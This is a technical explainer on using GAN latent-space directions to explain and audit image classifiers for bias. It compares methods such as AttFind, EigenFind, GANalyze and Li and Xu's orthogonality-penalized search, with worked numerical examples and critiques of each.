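A list can also consist of single StyleSpace channels, but there are thousands of them. *Explaining in Style* introduced AttFind, an algorithm that searches all the channels for a small set that together explain a classifier's predictions. To find out what raises the output for a label y, such as "female", the researcher runs these steps:

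1. Collect images that the classifier does not label as y.
2. Move every style coordinate up and then down in each image, and record each change in the logit for y.
3. Average the changes over the images, separately for each coordinate and each direction of movement.
4. Discard any coordinate for which moving up and moving down both raise the average.
5. Choose the coordinate and direction with the largest average rise.
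6. Remove the images whose logit rose by more than a set threshold under that change, since the chosen coordinate explains them.
7. Return to step 3 with the remaining images and coordinates, until no images are left or the list of chosen coordinates has reached its planned length.

Step 4 ensures that each result has a clear meaning, such as "more of this attribute makes the prediction more female". But it can also hide a real dependence. For example, if a classifier responded the same way to unusually light and unusually dark hair, AttFind would discard the coordinate for hair brightness.

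Removing explained images in step 6 stops the algorithm from returning several coordinates that all work on the same faces, but it does not guarantee the shortest explanation, as the example with four faces shows. Suppose A, B and C are style coordinates, the threshold is 0.8, and moving a coordinate the other way reverses its changes. AttFind first chooses A, with an average of 1.0, and removes the first face. On the other three, C in reverse changes the logits by 3, −3 and 3, which averages 1.0 and beats B's 0.9. AttFind therefore chooses C and removes two more faces. It then chooses B for the last face, although B alone would have flipped all four. If the researcher had asked for only two coordinates, AttFind would have returned A and C.

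AttFind's results are averages over many images, but the same coordinates can explain a single prediction. *Explaining in Style* describes two ways to do this. One tests each chosen coordinate separately on the image and shows those with the largest effects. The other adds changes one at a time, always choosing the coordinate that increases the effect most, until the label flips. For one leaf that the classifier labeled sick, three changes with small individual effects together flipped the label to healthy.

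### EigenFind on chest X-rays

Testing every style coordinate takes a lot of computation. In *CheXplaining in Style*, Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022) replaced the coordinates with a few eigenvectors of the kind SeFa computes from the generator's weights. They called the algorithm EigenFind and tested it on chest X-ray classifiers.

The computation in both algorithms grows with the number of edits, which is proportional to mn for AttFind and kn for EigenFind, where n is the number of images, m is the number of style coordinates, and k is the number of eigenvectors. The generator made 256 by 256 pixel images and had 3,040 style coordinates, excluding those in layers that affect only color. Atad and colleagues used 8 eigenvectors and 600 images for each disease. Moving in both directions along each candidate therefore requires about 3.6 million edited images for AttFind and 9,600 for EigenFind.

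They trained a separate classifier for each of three conditions, using an X-ray collection called CheXpert. These were cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). Each classifier had to separate patients with the condition from healthy ones. An encoder E, a network that converts an existing X-ray into a latent code, made it possible to edit real images. For each image x and eigenvector v, EigenFind generates

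G(E(x) + d·v)

with a step length d of 10. It records how much the classifier's logit changes and averages these changes over all images. Starting with the highest-scoring eigenvector, it then applies one eigenvector after another to the images, and counts an image as explained once its label flips.

Unlike AttFind, EigenFind does not recalculate the averages after it removes explained images. In the example with four faces, it would choose A and then B, which together flip every label, and would never reach C.

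The two algorithms explained similar shares of the images:

| Algorithm | Search time | Cardiomegaly | Pleural effusion | Atelectasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFind | 12 hours | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| EigenFind | 5 minutes | 95% | 91% | 94% |

EigenFind was 144 times faster on the same type of graphics processor. With a step of 10, the only length Atad and colleagues reported, a few eigenvectors flipped a classifier about as often as thousands of single channels. These results do not show that the flips are equally informative. An eigenvector changes many channels at once, so it may be harder to tell which attribute caused a flip.

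Radiologists from the same university hospital then assessed what the eigenvectors changed. Before looking at the edits, they listed 15 items, covering the main features and secondary findings of each disease. Atad and colleagues randomly picked 10 X-rays that the classifier had labeled healthy and moved them along each of the three highest-scoring eigenvectors. The radiologists marked which of the listed features appeared in the new images.

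Every feature on the list appeared along at least one eigenvector. For cardiomegaly, the heart became wider relative to the chest along all three eigenvectors. For pleural effusion, the pleural recess, the narrow space at the lower edge of the lung where fluid collects, became obstructed along all three. Several secondary findings, including a pacemaker and signs of older age in the cardiomegaly images, appeared along only one eigenvector.

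In a search for bias, most of these findings would be trivial solutions, because a classifier of enlarged hearts should respond to the width of the heart. The pacemaker and the patient's age are more interesting because neither is heart enlargement itself. Atad and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to associate them with disease.

The radiologists' marks do not establish that the classifier depends on pacemakers. The eigenvector that added a pacemaker also widened the heart, as did the one that made patients look older. In each case, either change could have caused the classifier's response. For atelectasis, a single eigenvector produced all five listed features. Testing the dependence on pacemakers would require adding one without changing the size of the heart.

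The assessment has other gaps. The results give marks for each eigenvector but not the number of images, out of 10, in which a feature appeared. The radiologists did not assess low-scoring or random eigenvectors for comparison, so some of the features might have appeared along those too. They looked for features they already associated with the diseases, so their list would not have included an unexpected cue, such as a text marker at the edge of the X-ray. *CheXplaining in Style* reports eigenvectors numbered as high as 18, but its comparison with AttFind used only the top 8. If the numbers follow the eigenvectors' order, some of those that mattered most to the classifier ranked below the top 8.

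EigenFind is also a hybrid of the two approaches, because its generator was trained using the classifier. Atad and colleagues first trained the classifier and kept it fixed. Then, following StylEx, they trained the generator, feeding the classifier's predicted label to both the generator and the discriminator. The eigenvector computation doesn't use the classifier, but training had already adapted the generator's weights to it. The study therefore doesn't show whether the eigenvectors of a generator trained without the classifier would flip as many labels.

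### Ranking directions with an attribute classifier

A different experiment compares lists from several unsupervised methods. Olson, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-GAN Auditing*, wanted to find out which attributes one generator can produce and another cannot. They measured what each direction changed with an attribute classifier trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 labeled attributes. They called it an "oracle" because they trusted it to recognize the attributes. For direction n, they computed

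aⁿ = E[ |C(G(z + α·δ_n)) − C(G(z))| ]

where δ_n is the direction, α is a step length that they fixed at 3, and C returns one prediction for each attribute. The result is a list of mean absolute changes, one per attribute. Sorting it shows, for example, whether a direction changes hats more than it changes anything else.

Olson and colleagues trained one StyleGAN2 on all of CelebA and seven others on versions with certain images removed, such as all faces with hats. They then checked whether each method could recover the missing attribute. The score was 1 divided by the attribute's rank in the sorted list, using the direction in which it ranked highest. The Olson, Liu and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for Cross-GAN Auditing*, results for three missing attributes correspond to these ranks:

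| Missing attribute | SeFa | Voynov and Babenko's method | LatentCLR | Hessian Penalty | Cross-GAN Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hats | 22nd | 3rd | 4th | 18th | 4th |
| Glasses | 9th | 20th | 3rd | 6th | 1st |
| Beards | 16th | 2nd | 5th | 6th | 16th |

SeFa's directions never changed hats more than 21 other attributes. Voynov and Babenko's method did well on hats and beards but badly on glasses. LatentCLR's results were the most even of the three, and its average score over the seven experiments was the highest, at 0.50, compared with 0.40 for Voynov and Babenko's method and 0.14 for SeFa. The main publication gives different averages (0.297, 0.254 and 0.167), apparently because it includes more pairings of the generators, but the methods rank in the same order.

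Olson and colleagues' method learns directions much as LatentCLR does, but it compares the effects of edits using a separate image-recognition network instead of the generator's own activations. It also rewards directions that lead to images the other generator is unlikely to make. Even so, it found beards no better than SeFa did. In a variant that used an attribute classifier as the recognition network, hats and beards ranked first, while glasses fell to 11th. This variant may have done well partly because the scoring also depended on an attribute classifier.

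These ranks reflect more than the lists themselves. For the existing methods, Olson and colleagues first matched directions between the two generators and set aside 12 pairs as common to both. Apparently only the remaining directions counted toward the score, so a bad match could lower a method's score.

They also compared the methods on one generator at a time, without any matching. They measured how far each direction concentrated on a single attribute using the entropy of the attribute classifier's predictions for the edited images, where lower is better. SeFa scored 4.01, Voynov and Babenko's method 2.51 and LatentCLR 2.35, the same order as in the recovery experiment. The measure is indirect, though, because it doesn't compare the edited images with the originals.

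This study uses the attribute classifier as a measuring tool and does not examine what the classifier relies on. The experiment shows which lists contain directions for hats, glasses or beards, but not which list would reveal the most about a gender classifier. The same formula would work for that purpose if a researcher replaced C with the gender classifier and ranked the directions by the single number the formula gives each one.

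### Attributes that are not on the list

Scoring can only pick the best of the directions that the unsupervised method supplied. In one example, Olson and colleagues ran LatentCLR on two generators, one trained on all of CelebA and the other only on its images without hats. The 16 directions for each generator included ones for short hair and eyeglasses. The generator trained on all of CelebA had no direction specifically for hats, even though its training images included them. If a gender classifier relied on hats, scoring that generator's 16 directions would at best identify one that changes hats along with something else. Because some direction always scores highest, the researcher also couldn't tell from the ranking that a hat direction was missing.

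Longer lists reduce this risk but require more edits. If the researcher scores thousands of directions on only a few images, the highest score is partly due to chance. Scoring the top directions again on new faces helps to remove those that ranked highly by chance.

A dependence can also be spread over several directions on the list. Suppose eight perpendicular directions of length 1 each raise the logit for "female" by 0.3, and their effects add and scale with step size. None reaches the 0.8 needed to flip a label, but a direction of the same length that combines all eight equally does, because it raises the logit by √8 × 0.3, or about 0.85. Scoring the eight separately would miss this direction. Even testing every combination would fail if the attribute needs a change that no combination can produce.

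## How is a direction optimized to change the classifier's output?

A search that uses the classifier can find a direction that combines several weak effects, because it isn't limited to a list of candidates. It starts from an arbitrary vector, measures how the classifier's output changes along it, and adjusts all of the vector's numbers to make that change larger. Because the generator and the classifier are both neural networks, a program can calculate the gradient, which is how much a small change to each number would affect the output. Gradient descent uses the gradient to adjust the vector in repeated small steps, each expected to make the classifier's output change more. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

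### One direction for one score

*GANalyze* learns a direction θ along which a step of size α raises a scoring model's output by α. The scoring model A returns one number per image, such as a prediction of how well people will remember it. The generator is BigGAN, which receives a class vector y alongside the latent code z, so the edit cannot raise the score by turning a dog into a cheeseburger. Training minimizes

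E[(A(G(z + αθ, y)) − (A(G(z, y)) + α))²]

If an image scores 0.60 and α is 0.20, the edited image should score 0.80. A score of 0.75 would contribute a squared error of 0.05² to the average.

The researchers trained θ on 400,000 random codes, each with a random class and an α between −0.5 and 0.5. On 1,500 new codes, the memorability score rose by 0.68 per unit of α, compared with the 1 that perfect training would have given.

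A search like this could find changes that affect the scoring model's output but not people's responses. To test this, the researchers showed the edited images to online workers, who pressed a key whenever an image repeated. Workers recognized images with a higher α more often. The fitted slope implies that the odds of recognizing an image roughly doubled between α = −0.2 and α = 0.2. The edits did not measurably change how well people could tell generated images from real photographs.

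### Why the direction changes several attributes at once

As α increased, the main object became larger, more central and more square or circular. Images also tended to become brighter, more colorful and less cluttered. These changes all happened along one direction, so the traversal does not show which of them raised the score. The researchers acknowledged that it was hard to say which factors affected memory because they were correlated.

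A follow-up experiment tested object size separately by training a new direction against a model that measures it. Enlarging the object improved people's memory of the images, mostly at positive values of α. This kind of test requires researchers to first suspect an attribute matters, and then to have a model that measures it.

The loss itself permits the mixing. Suppose a gender classifier's score rises by 0.3 per unit of hair length and by 0.4 per unit of change in face shape, and each attribute has its own latent coordinate. Any direction (a, b) with

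0.3a + 0.4b = 1

then has a loss of zero. This includes (3.33, 0), which changes only hair, and (0, 2.5), which changes only face shape. Gradient descent that starts from zero moves in proportion to (0.3, 0.4) and ends at (1.2, 1.6), which changes both. Taking gradient steps separately for each image would mix attributes in the same way, without even producing a direction that other images could share.

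Kocasari, Bag and colleagues (2022) objected to learning only one direction in *Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties*, because there may be several ways to raise a score. They learned k edits together, applying GANalyze's loss to each and penalizing similarity between edits. A small neural network computes each shift from the latent code, so the directions are not fixed. With k = 3, all three edits changed the scores by similar amounts but altered different things, such as the background, the colors or the object's position.

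Their method also followed α more closely than GANalyze did in their own comparison, with a slope of 0.90 against 0.52 for memorability and 0.62 against 0.27 for aesthetics. However, *GANalyze* originally reported slopes of 0.68 and 0.72 over a narrower range of α, so the advantage is uncertain. The penalty is also weaker than its formula suggests, because it compares the edited codes, which both contain the same z, instead of the shifts. Two very different shifts therefore still count as similar if they are small relative to z.

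Kocasari and colleagues' method and GANalyze both raised the same model's score when used to make images more emotionally positive. Measurements of the edits showed that Kocasari and colleagues' method made objects larger and more central, while GANalyze made them smaller and less central. A direction that raises the score may therefore also change features that don't generally raise it.

Neither method has a constraint against changing the target attribute itself. If a gender classifier replaced the memorability model, GANalyze would probably turn men into women, and each of the k edits could do the same in a slightly different way.

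### An attribute as a boundary in latent space

Li and Xu designed their search to find a biased attribute instead. They represent the unknown attribute as a flat boundary in latent space, called a hyperplane, which consists of all points x for which

n·x + o = 0

The vector n is perpendicular to the boundary and is the latent direction. The offset o sets the boundary's position. Both start with arbitrary values, and the search adjusts them to represent an attribute that is not known in advance.

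Each round begins with a random latent code z. Li and Xu move it to the nearest point on the boundary:

z_p = z − [(n·z + o) / ‖n‖²] n

Suppose the latent space has two dimensions, with n = (3, 4), o = −5 and z = (5, 0). Then n·z + o = 10 and ‖n‖² = 25, so the formula subtracts 0.4n from z and gives z_p = (3.8, −1.6). This point lies on the boundary, since 3 × 3.8 − 4 × 1.6 − 5 = 0.

The traversal then extends to both sides of z_p:

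z_i = z_p + α_i n/‖n‖, for i = 1, …, N

In the example, n/‖n‖ is (0.6, 0.8), so steps of −1 and 1 lead to (3.2, −2.4) and (4.4, −0.8). Without the projection, a code for a face with very long hair might produce a traversal from long hair to even longer hair. Centering the traversal on the boundary gives it the best chance of including both values of the attribute.

The generator turns the N codes into images, and the classifier returns a probability p_i for each one. The total variation loss is

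L_V = −log [ (1/(N − 1)) · Σ |p_{i+1} − p_i| ]

The expression in brackets is the total variation. Because of the minus sign, gradient descent on L_V increases the total variation. The logarithm makes the change in loss depend on the relative change in total variation, so raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the loss as much as raising it from 0.1 to 0.2. This helps at the start of a search, when an arbitrary direction may barely affect the classifier's output.

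The gradient passes from the loss back through the classifier, the images and the generator to n and o. For faces, Li and Xu used 1,000 rounds, each with one code and six images. One search therefore takes about 6,000 images, far fewer than AttFind needs, though each image also requires a gradient calculation.

### The trivial solution

Like the scoring rules for ready-made directions, the total variation loss does not exclude the trivial solution. If a traversal of six images gradually turns a man into a woman, an accurate gender classifier's probability of "female" rises from almost 0 to almost 1, which gives a total variation of about 0.2 and a loss of 1.6. If another traversal shortens a woman's hair and the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.70, the total variation is 0.05 and the loss is 3.0. Gradient descent on this loss alone therefore favors the first traversal.

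A direction that changes gender and hair length together may change the classifier's output more than a direction that changes only one of them, because the two effects can add up. In tests with planted biases, the directions that Li and Xu found produced more total variation on average than either the true biased attribute or the true target attribute did alone. They attributed this to the directions changing both attributes. A person looking at such a traversal would notice the gender change and could reasonably conclude that it explained the classifier's whole response.

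### The orthogonality penalty

To steer the search away from the target attribute, Li and Xu use a second hyperplane that they have already fitted with labels. Its perpendicular vector is n_t. If the search direction n is perpendicular to n_t, then n·n_t = 0 and

n_t·(z + αn) = n_t·z

for every step α. The code moves neither toward nor away from the gender boundary. To the extent that this flat boundary captures gender, the traversal leaves gender unchanged.

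The same approach can exclude biases the researcher already knows about. Li and Xu supplied hyperplanes for age, eyeglasses, pose and smiling, and the search then returned directions for attributes such as lighting and baldness. A researcher could also add each new direction to the excluded set and search again without new labels.

The version published at the 2021 International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) states the penalty as

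L_⊥ = n·n_t + Σ_k n·n_k

where n_k stands for the vector of each known attribute. The full loss is L_V + λL_⊥, with λ = 100 for faces. The earlier preprint prints the same formula.

As written, the formula does not do what Li and Xu intend. A perpendicular direction has a penalty of 0, but a direction opposite to n_t has a negative penalty. That opposite direction produces the same traversal from man to woman in reverse, so minimizing the penalty would lead back to the trivial solution. The penalty also has no lower limit, because multiplying n and o by the same large positive number can make a negative penalty arbitrarily low without changing the boundary or the traversal, and therefore without changing L_V.

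Squaring each product or taking its absolute value, and using vectors of length 1, would fix both problems, because the penalty would then reach its minimum of zero only at a right angle. Li and Xu's implementation probably did something similar, since the directions they report for faces are almost exactly perpendicular to the gender direction. Anyone reimplementing the method from the printed formula should make this correction.

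The quality of n_t limits how well the penalty works. When Li and Xu fitted each attribute's boundary separately on simple synthetic images, moving along one attribute's direction also changed others, so they fitted the boundaries together and forced them to be perpendicular. For the penalty, they left the planted bias out of this fit because in real use nobody would know the biased attribute in advance.

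### Can the penalty hide a bias?

The most important biases may be those most closely tied to the target. Suppose the target is gender, and most long-haired people in the generator's training photographs are women. The directions for hair length and gender may then be similar, so a penalty that excludes gender could also exclude hair length.

Limiting the search to directions perpendicular to the gender direction loses part of the hair direction, and the angle between the two determines how much. Suppose both have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The hair direction is then 0.8 times the gender direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction of length 1. The search can still find this perpendicular direction, and moving along it changes hair length, but by less for the same distance. With a cosine of 0.99, the perpendicular part shrinks to 0.14, and the search may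 miss it.

Li and Xu respond that their penalty is soft, so the direction can keep some alignment with the target if this increases the total variation enough. They had also tried a strict constraint, but with it the search failed to find the biased attribute. How soft the penalty is depends partly on whether it uses absolute values or squares. With λ = 100 and vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.1 adds 10 to the loss with absolute values but only 1 with squares. Raising the total variation from 0.01 to 0.2 lowers the loss by 3, which outweighs the penalty only with squares. The nearly perpendicular directions they found for faces suggest that the penalty left little room for alignment in practice.

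Li and Xu argue more convincingly that the hair and gender directions should overlap less in StyleGAN's W space than in its Z space. They found a direction for baldness or hair length in W but not in Z. They add that the generator and the classifier can have different training data, so a correlation that biased the classifier may be weaker in the generator. This helps only if the researcher has access to such a generator.

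The most direct solution is to use a generator that makes images of only one class. A generator trained only on cats cannot turn a cat into a dog, so the search can drop the penalty and use L_V alone. Li and Xu did this for cats, towers, conference rooms and bedrooms. They found, for example, that the cat classifier's output depended on how light or dark the fur was. For a gender classifier, a researcher could train one generator on women's faces and another on men's. Hair length could then vary no matter how closely it was tied to gender in the original collection.

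This removes the need for a labeled gender direction, but someone still has to sort the training photographs by gender, and each class needs its own generator. Without the penalty, the loss does not prevent the search from finding a direction that distorts the cat until the classifier no longer recognizes it. The traversal's limited length makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

### Searching only within one facial feature

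Another way to avoid mixed directions is to restrict the search to changes a person can name in advance. In *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) first identify parts of StyleGAN2's latent space that each control one facial feature, such as eye shape or lip color. They then search within each part for the change that most affects a classifier's output.

To find the part that controls the mouth, they use a face parser, a network that marks regions of a face. Let h(u) contain the mouth pixels of the image with latent code u. For a small step α along a direction d of length 1,

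‖h(u + αd) − h(u)‖² ≈ α² dᵀJᵀJd

where J is the matrix of derivatives of h. This is the same problem that SeFa solves, with J in place of the generator's first weight matrix. Eigenvectors of JᵀJ with large eigenvalues change the mouth, while those with eigenvalues near zero leave it almost unchanged. Repeating the calculation for the rest of the image shows which directions leave everything else alone. The directions that meet both conditions form the subspace for the mouth.

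Using a different measurement gives a different subspace. For example, a landmark detector, which locates points such as the corners of the eyes, makes it possible to separate a feature's shape from its color. The matrix J varies between images, but subspaces computed from one or two faces usually worked on other faces too.

The search then changes u to raise the classifier's logit, keeping only the part of each gradient step that lies in the chosen subspace. In the earlier example with gradient (0.3, 0.4), a search restricted to hair would use (0.3, 0), so the face shape would stay the same. Li and colleagues applied this to a classifier that predicts whether CelebA's annotators would judge a person attractive. The classifier's score rose with larger and darker eyes, redder lips, lighter skin and a smaller mouth. This lets a researcher see how the classifier responds to each feature separately,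 which GANalyze's single direction cannot show.

All images share the same subspace, but the search optimizes a new shift for each one. If the classifier has a consistent dependence, the shifts should be similar across many faces. Edits sometimes also changed regions they weren't meant to, especially when landmarks defined the subspace, and the classifier could have responded to those changes.

The larger limitation is that the search covers only features that someone has defined a way to measure. Li and colleagues note that their subspaces make up a very small portion of the latent space. If the classifier depended on lighting or the background, the search would miss it unless a researcher had thought to create a subspace for that feature.

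### From the classifier's activations to latent codes

The searches described so far use the classifier's output. In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube instead start from the activations of the classifier's penultimate layer, which the final layer turns into logits. They learn a map from these activations to the W space of StyleGAN-XL, a generator that covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

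Linear regression finds the map f that best predicts an image's W code w from its classifier activations r. The training data are 5,000 correctly classified, generated images for each of several classes. When new images went through the classifier, the map and the generator, the results looked very similar to the originals.

To see what a single unit in the layer represents, Wehrheim and colleagues change its activation, use the map f to convert the new activations to a W code, and generate the image. Because f is linear, raising unit j's activation by δ shifts the code by δ·f_j, where f_j is the same vector for every image. Each unit therefore has its own latent direction, which doesn't need to be optimized separately.

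They also search for changes to the activations that turn one class into another. The search looks for a shift Δr that minimizes

−o_target(r + Δr) + 0.6·o_orig(r + Δr) − 10·cos(f(r), f(r + Δr))

Here o_target and o_orig are the logits of the new and the original class. The cosine term keeps the new W code similar to the old one, so the image still shows a recognizably similar object. The search stops once the classifier assigns the generated image to the new class, or after 2,000 steps. The gradient passes only through the final layer and the linear map, so the search does not need derivatives of the generator.

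This search is meant to change the target class, so for a gender classifier it would return the trivial solution, a direction that changes gender itself. To find which features changed, Wehrheim and colleagues use a segmentation network that marks nine parts, such as eyes and tongue. The network needs only five labeled images per class. They then measure five properties of each part, including area and brightness. These measurements describe the change more objectively than a person's impression, but they cannot distinguish a biased attribute from the features that define the class.

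Another problem is that the regression learns which latent features tend to occur with an activation, whether or not they cause it. Suppose a unit responds only to long hair, and long-haired people in the generated images often wear earrings. Raising the unit's activation may then produce an image with longer hair and earrings, although earrings don't affect the classifier's output. Editing only the earrings and rerunning the classifier would reveal the mistake.

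### What access each search needs

All five methods need more than the classifier's predictions.

| Method | Access to the classifier or scoring model | Labels or other models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GANalyze* | Gradients of the output | None | One direction for all images |
| Kocasari and colleagues | Gradients of the output | None | Several edits that vary with the code |
| Li and Xu | Gradients of the output | Labels for the target and known attributes, or a generator for each class | One direction for all images |
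| Li and colleagues | Gradients of the output | A face parser and a landmark detector | A separate shift for each image within a shared subspace |
| Wehrheim and colleagues | Activations and the final layer | Five segmented images per class, for measuring the changes | One direction per unit, and a separate shift for each image |

A company that sells a gender classifier may let customers submit images and see only the predicted probabilities. A researcher can still use such a classifier to score a ready-made list of directions. Li and Xu's search could in principle work too, if the researcher estimated the gradient by changing one number of the direction at a time and observing the effect. With 512 numbers and six images per traversal, 1,000 rounds would require about 3 million predictions, compared with 6,000 when gradients are available.

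## Why can the two searches return different attributes?

Even with the same generator, latent space and classifier, the two searches can return different attributes because they select directions by different criteria. PCA favors attributes that vary a lot between faces, while classifier-guided search favors attributes that have a large effect on the classifier, which can be rare or subtle.

### A generator with three attributes

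Suppose a face generator's latent code has only three numbers, which separately control pose, gender and earrings. Across random codes, pose has a variance of 9, gender 4 and earrings 0.25. A gender classifier computes its logit for "female" as

ℓ = 2·gender + 1·earrings

The classifier does not use pose, and earrings are its only biased attribute. A step of length 1 along the direction (p, g, e) changes the logit by 2g + e.

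PCA returns pose, gender and earrings, in that order. If the researcher keeps only the first two components and sets gender aside as the target attribute, only pose is left, and it has no effect on the logit. The search then misses earrings, the only bias, even though the two components hold 98% of the variance. If the researcher keeps all three components, scoring identifies earrings, which change the logit by 1.

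An optimized direction does not depend on the variances. If the only constraint is that the direction has length 1, the best one is proportional to the classifier's coefficients (0, 2, 1), which gives (0, 0.89, 0.45). It changes the logit by about 2.24, of which gender contributes 1.79 and earrings 0.45. The traversal would mostly show a man turning into a woman. If the direction must also be perpendicular to gender, the search returns earrings alone.

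| Search | Direction (pose, gender, earrings) | Change in logit per unit step |
|---|---|---|
| PCA with two components, gender set aside | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| PCA with three components, gender set aside | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Optimization without a constraint | (0, 0.89, 0.45) | 2.24 |
| Optimization perpendicular to gender | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

### Attributes below the cut-off

StyleGAN2's W space has 512 components, and few researchers will inspect them all. In the face model that Härkönen and colleagues studied, the first 100 components account for 85% of the variance and the first 400 for 98.5%. One of their edits, which turns hair white, uses component 57, so a researcher who inspected only the first 50 would have missed it.

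In *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization*, Vali and Bäckström (2024) looked through the first 25 SeFa directions for StyleGAN2 faces and labeled the useful ones. They also searched for the layers where each edit worked best.

| SeFa index | Attribute |
|---|---|
| 2 | Gender |
| 5 | Head rotation |
| 8 | Eyeglasses, or race in other layers |
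| 9 | Age |
| 15 | Baldness |
| 18 | Hair color |
| 21 | Smile, or beard in other layers |
| 22 | Fatness |
| 24 | Makeup |

A list of SeFa's top ten directions would include gender but not beards or makeup, which a gender classifier could easily rely on. A classifier-guided search does not depend on SeFa's ranking, so it can find both attributes if they affect the classifier's output.

These labels come from two people's inspection of one generator, so the positions may not hold elsewhere. For example, eyeglasses appear at index 8 here, although SeFa found no usable direction for them in ProGAN. Earrings are not among the labels, and they may have a direction beyond the first 25 or no direction of their own.

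Vali and Bäckström saw a similar pattern with their unsupervised method, which fits a chain of connected line segments to the W codes and treats each segment as a possible direction. A chain with 4 points was enough to find head rotation. They found gender with 32 points, age with 64, and smiling, hair color, makeup and baldness with 4,096. Finding subtle attributes therefore meant searching a much longer list of segments.

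### Blended directions on a list

A long list can still fail to separate the attributes. If pose and earrings had the same variance, say 1, a direction (a, b) of length 1 in the plane of these two attributes would have the variance

a²·1 + b²·1 = 1

whatever a and b are. PCA then has no reason to prefer pose and earrings to their sum and difference, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each of these changes both attributes and shifts the logit by 0.71 in one direction or the other. A researcher who watches the head turn as earrings appear could wrongly conclude that the classifier depends on pose. An optimized direction perpendicular to gender would still be earrings alone, because pose does not affect the logit.

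Exact ties are unlikely, and a large sample can distinguish close variances. Härkönen and colleagues used a million codes, enough that a 1% difference between two variances would typically leave PCA's directions only about 5 degrees off.

Correlated attributes are a more common cause of blending. Women in photographs wear earrings more often than men do, so the generator's codes for gender and earrings may be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 and the original variances, PCA's last component becomes (−0.13, 0.99) in gender and earrings. Moving along it adds earrings and makes the face slightly more masculine. These changes have opposite effects on the logit, so the component's total effect is 0.73 instead of 1, and the score understates the classifier's dependence on earrings. More samples would not correct this, because the correlation is not a sampling error.

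Removing the target attribute from the list can also remove a bias that shares its direction. Härkönen and colleagues' first component is their gender direction for StyleGAN2 faces, and they restrict the same component to a single layer for their makeup edit. A researcher who discards that component to avoid the trivial solution also loses the makeup edit.

PCA and SeFa also require their directions to be perpendicular, and Vali and Bäckström point out that attribute directions in W space need not be. If the true directions for gender and hair length are 60 degrees apart, a set of perpendicular directions can include one of them exactly, but not both.

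Vali and Bäckström measured how strongly real directions blend attributes by moving 1,000 codes 20 steps each way along each direction. They then correlated the step number with predicted gender, age, smiling, race and three head angles, and scaled the seven values to add up to 1. SeFa's age direction scored 0.48 for gender and only 0.25 for age. A gender classifier's output would probably change strongly along this "age" direction even if age itself had no effect on the output.

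GANSpace's smile direction scored 0.53 for age and 0.005 for smiling. This is hard to reconcile with the test by Yüksel and colleagues, in which GANSpace removed smiles almost completely. These scores are scaled correlations, which measure how consistently an attribute changes relative to the others, not how much it changes. They also depend on the accuracy of the attribute predictors. They are better evidence that a direction mixes attributes than of the size of each change.

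### Blended directions from optimization

In the example, the unconstrained search finds a direction that changes both earrings and gender, much as the single direction in *GANalyze* changed several attributes at once. When Li and Xu left out their orthogonality penalty in tests with planted biases, the directions they found were about as close to the target attribute as to the bias.

Excluding the target does not separate the biases from one another. Add a fourth latent number for hair length, and let the classifier compute

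ℓ = 2·gender + 1·earrings + 0.75·hair

The best direction perpendicular to gender is now 0.8 earrings and 0.6 hair. Moving along it changes both attributes together and changes the logit by 1.25. A ready-made list with a separate direction for each attribute would let us measure their individual effects, which are 1 for earrings and 0.75 for hair.

Searching again with this direction excluded does not help in the example. The remaining direction in the plane of earrings and hair is (0.6, −0.8), and its effects cancel:

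0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0

With a linear classifier, the second search would find nothing, even though the classifier relies on two biased attributes. Real classifiers are not linear, so earrings may matter more for some faces and hair for others. A second search can then find something new, but what it finds may not be a single attribute.

The blend also depends on how the search measures distance. In the original example, a step of length 1 is two standard deviations for earrings but only half a standard deviation for gender. If the search measured steps in standard deviations instead, the same classifier would have coefficients of 4 for gender and 0.5 for earrings. The best unconstrained direction would then be (0.99, 0.12), and a viewer might not notice the earrings.

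### Why images alone cannot identify the attributes

It might seem that a better unsupervised method could always recover the true attributes. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can do this for arbitrary generators without further assumptions. Their theorem concerns a latent code z with d > 1 independent coordinates, whose density is therefore a product:

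p(z) = p(z₁) · p(z₂) · … · p(z_d)

For any such distribution, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f that map the set of possible codes onto itself and have both of these properties:

- ∂f_i(u)/∂u_j ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere. Every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z, so the two sets of coordinates are completely entangled.
- P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for all u. The new codes have exactly the same distribution as the old ones.

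A generator that uses f(z) as its latent code can therefore produce the same images with the same frequencies as one that uses z. Someone who sees only the images cannot tell which set of coordinates contains the true attributes, and a method that correctly separates one set must mix the other.

To construct f, the proof converts each coordinate to a standard normal distribution, rotates or reflects the code so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones, and then reverses the conversion. The rotation or reflection leaves the distribution unchanged because the joint distribution of independent standard normal coordinates is the same in every direction. The same symmetry causes PCA's problem with equal variances, but the theorem also covers unequal variances and distributions that are not normal.

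The original example shows how. If pose and earrings are normally distributed with variances 9 and 0.25, define

pose′ = (pose + 6·earrings) / √2

earrings′ = (pose/6 − earrings) / √2

The new attributes, pose′ and earrings′, are also independent, with variances of 9 and 0.25. PCA found pose and earrings because it assumes that attributes are perpendicular directions, which was true in the example. If the real attributes were pose′ and earrings′, the latent codes would have the same distribution and PCA would return the same directions, but each direction would change both real attributes.

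*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the result holds even with infinite data, so collecting more images does not solve the problem. A method needs either some form of supervision or assumptions that fit the data.

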